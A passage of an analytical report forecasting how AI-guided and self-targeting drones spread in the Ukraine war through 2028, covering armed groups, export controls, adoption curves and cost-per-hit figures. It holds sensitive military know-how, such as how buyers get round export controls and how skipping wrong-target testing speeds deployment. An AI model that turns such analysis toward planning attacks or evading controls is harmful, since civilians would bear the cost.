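The first half of this argument is strong, but the second is weaker. Guided drones need less pilot training, and a group that lost its best pilot could still attack. Software can be copied exactly from one drone to the next, without the training that each new pilot needs.

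Pilots cause only a small share of drone failures. In Jajcay's count, far more drones failed because they were too faulty to take off or did not explode on arrival. Software wouldn't have fixed either problem, and a group without good technicians would probably have more of both.

Terminal guidance has helped in Ukraine mainly by defeating jamming, so armed groups gain less from it if the police or soldiers they face have no jammers. If governments buy jammers widely, Ukraine's experience suggests that armed groups would look for onboard guidance, as armies did. A government that buys only jammers may therefore be protected for a few years and then face weapons that resist jamming.

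The supply of explosives also limits armed groups, because states control military explosives and watch for theft. A group with a hundred drones and very little explosive can still kill people, but it can't sustain a campaign.

A state sponsor could remove several of these limits at once by supplying finished weapons, explosives and instructors. Kempkey and colleagues note that building networks of proxy forces has usually taken decades of training, supplies and money. They predict that AI might shorten this process, but with little confidence, because nobody has documented a case. For now, an armed group's drone attacks probably depend more on its sponsor than on its access to software.

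### What export controls can stop

Governments require export licences to try to keep military technology from their rivals. This is difficult with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, investigators found Nvidia computers, which are dual-use and easy to resell, in Russian drones.

The controls failed to keep the computers out of Russian weapons. The module that Ukraine found in a Russian cruise missile went from the factory into the missile in at most 17 months.

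The controls may still have raised the price of modules, but this would matter only for the cheapest weapons. If resale doubled the cost of a $300 module, the hit rate needed to break even would rise from 26 to 37.5 percent for a $400 FPV drone, but only from 15.09 to 15.18 percent for a $50,000 long-range drone.

Controls are more likely to slow mass production than to prevent a first attack. Testing a few dozen self-targeting drones takes a few dozen modules, which a single reseller could supply. Putting a module in each of the 54,000 Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in 2025 would have taken about 4,500 a month. Orders of that size are easier for a manufacturer to notice, although a determined buyer can spread them among many companies.

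The American ban on Chinese parts has affected supply much more than Western export rules on Russia have, even though it restricts a buyer instead of a seller. This is because the Pentagon wants to obey its own rule and can inspect each drone before accepting it, while Russia wants to evade Western rules and no Western official inspects its factories.

Open-source software is even harder to control, because anyone who has downloaded it can pass it on. Righetti and Boulanin find that robotics has no specific regulation, and little guidance, on risky publications. They oppose closing research indiscriminately, since openness also makes civilian robots safer and cheaper. Instead, they suggest measures such as releasing sensitive work in stages or only to trusted users. Licences that forbid weapons use, like the one Boston Dynamics applies to its robots, may deter companies that fear a lawsuit,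 but they won't deter a cartel.

The owner of Ukraine's data platform can check each partner, keep the images on its own computers and withdraw access later. A government has no such control over a computer module once a shop has sold it, so controls on combat data, instructors and finished weapons are likely to achieve more than controls on ordinary electronics.

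## How fast autonomous weapons could multiply

Ukraine could build about 7 million drones with terminal guidance in 2028, up from roughly 100,000 in 2025. The plausible range is wide, from 1.3 million to 23 million, mainly because nobody has published the share of drones that have terminal guidance. Self-targeting drones are too few and too secret to estimate in the same way, but an army whose drones already had suitable hardware could probably begin mass use of self-targeting drones two to 16 months after deciding to.

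### Output times share

The number of autonomous drones a country builds in a year is its total drone production multiplied by the autonomous share. At 7 million drones a year, shares of 5, 20 and 50 percent would give 350,000, 1.4 million and 3.5 million autonomous drones, respectively. The smallest figure is 35 times the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024. Terminal guidance and self-targeting need separate shares, because an army can adopt the first widely without ever permitting the second.

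New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again when only the most reluctant users remain. In the simplest version, the odds (the share divided by the remainder) grow by a fixed factor k each year:

s_t/(1 − s_t) = k^t × s_0/(1 − s_0).

While the share is small, it grows almost k-fold a year. The table starts from 0.5 percent in 2024.

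| Growth factor | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 24% | 56% |
| 10 | 5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |

The two curves are three percentage points apart in 2025 but 59 points apart in 2027, so a small error in the early data leads to a large error two years later.

### Fitting the curve

The early data are poor. Snake Island Institute (2026), which surveyed Ukraine's private defence industry in February, notes that wartime secrecy keeps some figures from the public. The best available method is to add up how many guidance systems manufacturers say they have supplied.

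NORDA Dynamics reported more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. According to Odessa Journal's *The Ukrainian startup Norda Dynamics, which develops software for automatic drone targeting*, it had sold 10,000 software licences by late 2024, which leaves about 40,000 for 2025. X-Drone claimed 30,000 weapons. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* reports that Auterion promised 33,000 modules by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract ten times larger than its previous one. Counting 40,000 for NORDA, the three companies' total is about 103,000, or 2.6 percent of the 4 million drones that Ukraine built.

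This estimate could be too high if Auterion delivered late or if units left modules unused. It is more likely too low, because it leaves out The Fourth Law and dozens of smaller makers. If these other makers supplied as many as the three named companies combined, the share was about 5 percent.

The starting share is also uncertain. The 10,000 drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were 0.5 percent of that year's output, but if NORDA's 10,000 licences went to other drones, the share was already 1 percent. These possibilities give very different growth factors.

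| Share in 2024 | Factor if the 2025 share was 2.6% | Factor if the 2025 share was 5.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 5.4 |

A factor of 4 is a reasonable middle estimate. But a curve with an adjustable start and slope can be fitted exactly to any two points, so the fit doesn't show that guidance is following an S-curve.

The evidence for 2026 is mostly indirect. In July, Auterion and SkyFall began delivering 50,000 guided Shrike drones, paid for by Germany (Janes, 2026). That is about 0.6 percent of the 9 million drones Ukraine has the money to buy. ArmyInform's *Smart Weapons* (2026) reports that in August Ukraine's Defence Ministry said its forces were using more than 70 AI and machine-vision systems and that it wanted machine vision on all their drones. The ministry didn't say what share of the drones already had it.

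At a factor of 4, Ukraine would have built more than 800,000 guided drones in 2026, about 17 times the Shrike order. With some 200 companies now making AI-enabled drones, this is possible but unproven. A factor of 10 would mean at least 3 million, which is hard to believe. *Ukraine's autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale* (Smith, 2026) reports that Major Maksym Gromov, whose unit flies The Fourth Law's guided drones, said at an industry event in March that guidance on even half of the drones Ukraine buys would transform the battlefield. Guidance on that many drones was evidently still a long way off.

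Reported jamming losses are limited evidence of how many Ukrainian FPV drones have working guidance. DroneXL (2026) cites a report in *The Times* that jamming causes roughly 90 percent of these drones to crash before they reach their targets, which would mean very few had working guidance. But StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts fibre-optic drones at 32 percent of Ukraine's drones in April, and radio jamming can't bring those down. The 90 percent figure therefore can't apply to every FPV drone unless nearly all the fibre-optic drones belong to other classes.

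### What past forecasts got wrong

Forecasts of Ukrainian drone production have mostly been close or too low, while forecasts of how quickly guidance would spread have been far too high.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's goal for 2024 | 1 million drones | About 2.2 million |
| OSW's expectation for all drones in 2025 | More than 4.5 million | More than 4 million |
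| OSW's expectation for FPV drones in 2025 | More than 2 million | About 3 million |
| Bondar's estimate of Ukraine's aim for 2025 | AI guidance on half of the drones bought | Probably 3 to 5 percent |
| The Fourth Law's founder, September 2025 | Similar guidance on most front-line drones within six to nine months | No count, but half was still a hope in March 2026 |

Ukraine exceeded the 2024 goal even by a stricter count, since OSW reports that the government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones that year. Companies already knew how to make the drones and could increase production once they had orders.

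For guidance's share to rise from 0.5 percent to half in a single year, its odds would have had to grow about 200-fold. In autumn 2025 a Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, for its article *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, that his side had seen no widespread practical use of such systems. Gusts near the ground could push a drone off course, and the software couldn't initiate a second pass. The article also reports that some units had the technology while others had no experience with it, which may be why visitors to different units came away with opposite impressions.

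Fibre-optic drones spread much faster. OSW reports that the first Ukrainian units received them in April 2025. If StrategyPage's figure is right, they made up almost a third of Ukraine's drones a year later. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) supports this. By April 21, Ukraine had delivered 92 percent of the previous year's total, which is about three times the 2025 pace.

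Ukrainian factories and buyers can therefore switch much of their output to a new kind of drone in about a year. Guidance spread slowly in 2025, probably more because of how well it worked than because of how fast factories could change. If so, its use could grow faster as the software improves. Gromov's unit launched 608 guided drones in five months, and 436 of them (72 percent) hit their targets, including 284 that hit moving vehicles or people. This is the best available count of hits per launch, but it comes from one unit and was reported at an event that the drone's maker helped organise.

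### Three cases to 2028

The estimates below cover only Ukraine, because there is too little information about the guided share of Russian drones. If Russia kept pace, the total would roughly double.

Fibre-optic cable limits the share of drones with guidance, s, if crews see no reason to add guidance to a drone whose link is already safe from jamming. If L is the highest value s can reach, the odds become s/(L − s). If a third of all drones use cable, L is about 67 percent.

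| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided share in 2025 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Growth factor | 2.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Highest possible share | 30% | 67% | 100% |
| Output in 2026 | 7 million | 9 million | 10 million |
| Output in 2027 | 7 million | 12 million | 20 million |
| Output in 2028 | 7 million | 15 million | 25 million |

The low case assumes that Ukraine can't afford more drones and that its other forces use as much cable as the National Guard does. The middle case adds 3 million drones a year, the increase planned for 2026. The high case assumes that Ukraine makes 20 million drones a year, as Zelensky claimed it would, and that guidance becomes good enough for units to want it on every drone.

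| Estimate of guided drones built | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 400,000 (6%) | 840,000 (9%) | 2.4 million (24%) |
| 2027 | 780,000 (11%) | 3.1 million (26%) | 13 million (65%) |
| 2028 | 1.3 million (18%) | 7.2 million (48%) | 23 million (92%) |

In the middle case, the number of guided drones rises eightfold in 2026, nearly fourfold in 2027 and a little more than twofold in 2028. At first, most of the increase comes from growth in the share of drones that are guided. Once that share nears its limit, the number of guided drones can grow only as fast as drone production.

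Better guidance could also reduce the number of drones an army needs. At Gromov's hit rate, the 7.2 million guided drones of 2028 would make about 5.2 million hits, more than twice as many as the strikes of all kinds that Ukraine verified in 2026 by mid-November. There may not be that many targets worth attacking. At the same hit rate, 2.8 million drones would be enough for 2 million hits, so a government short of money might buy fewer drones and spend the savings on artillery or air defence.

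Output and share depend on each other, although the formula treats them as independent. Kempkey and colleagues use similar multiplicative models for the risk of war and warn that treating causes separately can miss how they reinforce one another or count a shared cause twice. Here the war is a shared cause. It gives governments a reason to pay for drones, exposes those without guidance to jamming and produces footage for training better software, so low output and slow adoption would probably occur together.

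### What changes the estimate most

The next table changes one assumption in the middle case at a time.

| Change | Guided drones built in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 million |
| The growth factor is 2.5 | 3.9 million |
| The growth factor is 6 | 9.0 million |
| Funding keeps output at 9 million a year | 4.3 million |
| A parts shortage cuts output by a third | 4.8 million |
| A ceasefire begins in January 2027 | 1.3 million |
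| Cable spreads to 70 percent of drones | 3.9 million |
| Units stop using cable | 9.5 million |
| Countermeasures cut the growth factor to 2 from 2027 | 3.9 million |
| A treaty bans self-targeting drones | 7.2 million |
| A scandal ends foreign funding for a third of guided drones | 4.8 million |

A ceasefire makes the largest difference. It could slow production a great deal and still leave more guided drones in existence than continued war would, because crews would no longer be using them up. The estimate assumes that output falls to 5 million drones a year and that the growth factor halves to 2. After two years, Ukraine would have about 2.1 million unused guided drones from that period's production. If the war continued and drones lasted three months on average, the stock of guided drones in 2028 would be about 1.8 million.

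Money limits the number of drones more than it limits their guidance, because a government that can pay for the drones can almost certainly pay to guide them. A $75 guidance module on each of 9 million drones would cost $675 million. Ukraine signed drone contracts worth about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026).

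Parts could be a bigger problem, especially thermal cameras, which let drones work at night. Executives at Odd Systems, a Ukrainian camera maker, told the March event that one in five thermal cameras produced worldwide ends up in Ukraine. They said the European Union's yearly output would last Ukraine only three to four months and cost four times as much. Odd Systems had a reason to stress the shortage because it was announcing its own camera factory, but Ukraine does depend on Chinese suppliers.

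Russia, by contrast, relies heavily on American chips for the AI in its drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 parts relevant to AI in recovered Russian drones and other uncrewed systems. American companies accounted for 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory, while China supplied less than 9 percent of the 705 parts. Russia depends on China for much of the rest of the drone, so cutting Chinese exports would mainly reduce how many drones it can make, while tightening controls on American chips would mainly reduce the share of its drones with AI guidance.

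Countermeasures can slow the adoption of guided drones by raising their cost per hit. At a 72 percent hit rate, a $475 guided drone costs about $660 per hit. If a new disguise halved the hit rate, that cost would rise to about $1,320, almost the same as when a pilot hits 30 percent of the time with a $400 drone. Units with good pilots would then have little reason to switch until developers retrained the software. If the annual growth factor fell from 4 to 2 for two years, the guided share would end up one year behind.

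The share of drones controlled by fibre-optic cable could also change quickly, because another rise in fibre prices like the one in 2026 would lead some units to use autonomous guidance instead.

A treaty against drones that choose their own targets wouldn't affect terminal guidance if it let software finish an attack on a target a person had chosen. A scandal could reduce the supply more. Germany is paying for the 50,000 Shrikes, and the Pentagon paid for Auterion's 33,000 modules, nearly a third of the known total for 2025. Either government might stop paying if guided drones killed many civilians, even if a pilot had chosen every target. Ukraine could replace some of the money, so the table probably overstates the lasting effect.

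The growth factor is the most important unknown apart from a ceasefire, which nobody can forecast from production data. The Defence Ministry could greatly narrow the range for the growth factor by publishing how many guided drones it received in 2025 and 2026.

### Why self-targeting drones have no curve

The public evidence of self-targeting drones in Ukraine consists of a few tests, which involved ten drones in 2024, about six in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and an unknown number over Crimea. A trend drawn from the two known counts would show a decline, even though both armies appear to have expanded their testing.

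More data may not appear soon. The Ukrainian government will probably never confirm the 2024 test, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and the drones often leave no record.

Counting drones with suitable hardware doesn't show how many choose their own targets. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that the same simple image-recognition tools can let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly toward one. When NPR watched the company test its drone, a pilot selected the target.

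The share of drones that choose their own targets could stay close to zero for years and then jump within months. It may not follow an S-curve because a few political and military leaders decide whether to allow it, whereas terminal guidance spreads through thousands of separate choices by units and manufacturers.

Parts of the technology are already in daily use. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that its software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in drone video and takes 2.2 seconds to find each item. A cheap drone could miss the other 30 percent and still be good enough, but the figure doesn't count false detections, which could lead a drone to attack a civilian truck or its own side's soldiers.

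### From a decision to mass use

If drones already carry cameras and computers, an army can make them autonomous without waiting for new factories, but it still has to finish the software, adapt it to different drones, test it and distribute it.

| Step | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Make the software ready for mass use | Already done | 8 months |
| Adapt it to each drone design | 1 month | 1 month |
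| Test for strikes on wrong targets | Skipped | 4 months |
| Get it into most of the suitable drones | 1 month | 3 months |
| Total | 2 months | 16 months |

The eight-month figure comes from NORDA's experience with terminal guidance. Its chief executive told ITKeyMedia that the company spent that long fixing faults between sending its first samples to the front and having a product ready for production. Self-targeting software may take longer because it must also select targets.

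Distributing new software takes about a month if units can install it themselves. If only new drones come with it and drones wait three months on average before use, it reaches 63 percent of the stock after three months.

Testing makes the largest difference between a careful army and a reckless one, because an army that doesn't mind killing civilians can skip it. At the pace of Gromov's unit, one unit would need almost three years to make the 4,300 test flights that could show a wrong-target rate below 0.07 percent, and ten units would need three and a half months. If observers saw only one result in five, ten units would need about a year and a half.

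These delays apply only to drones with suitable hardware. Some cheap modules can follow a marked target but can't search for one, so an army would have to replace them. Some steps could overlap, which would shorten the careful route, but one serious accident during testing could make it much longer.

### Forecasts for self-targeting drones

People close to the war expect machines to choose targets soon. In September 2025, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 people would be "fully or partially removed" from decisions to attack targets, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Zaluzhnyi's prediction is easy to satisfy because it includes partial removal, which already happened in the tests in Zaporizhzhia.

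The median forecast on Metaculus (2025) put the date when a G-20 country would field lethal AI weapons that act without human control at May 2031. Forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that this would happen by late April 2029 and a 25 percent chance that it would happen after July 2037. Only 17 people had made forecasts, all before the attack in Zaporizhzhia. Russia is a G-20 member, so 2031 now looks too late unless the question requires much more than combat tests.

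Forecasters responding to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) collectively put the chance of an acknowledged lethal strike on a person in the following year at 0 percent. Because the question covered only acknowledged strikes, the forecast could be right even if the military carried out such a strike in secret.

The first autonomous weapons used in large numbers will most likely be long-range drones, because they fly beyond reliable radio links and a better computer adds little to their price. Ukraine builds about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026), which would be 365,000 a year. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, *Ukraine's jet-drone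 kill rate just hit 55%*, 2026). At $50,000 each, that would buy 240,000, or fewer if the jet-powered models cost more.

| Case | Self-targeting drones built by one army in 2028 | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Hundreds | Leaders allow only tests |
| Middle | About 30,000 | One long-range drone in ten chooses its own target |
| High | About 2 million | One guided drone in ten does so, in the high case for guidance |

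These are estimates of what different decisions would lead to, not projections from a fitted curve. The high case needs a decision by the end of 2027 even on the fast route, and probably a year earlier for an army that tests carefully.

Treaties and scandals matter much more here than for terminal guidance. But the experts appointed in Geneva will work until the end of 2028, so a binding agreement is unlikely to take effect in time to change these numbers. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave a 5 percent chance that the United States would sign a ban before 2031, although that forecast came before the Geneva agreement.

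A scandal could keep Ukraine in the low case, because foreign governments pay for so many of its weapons. It would probably have less effect on Russia. By December, five months after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, officials and analysts were reporting more Russian drones with AI target detection over Kyiv.
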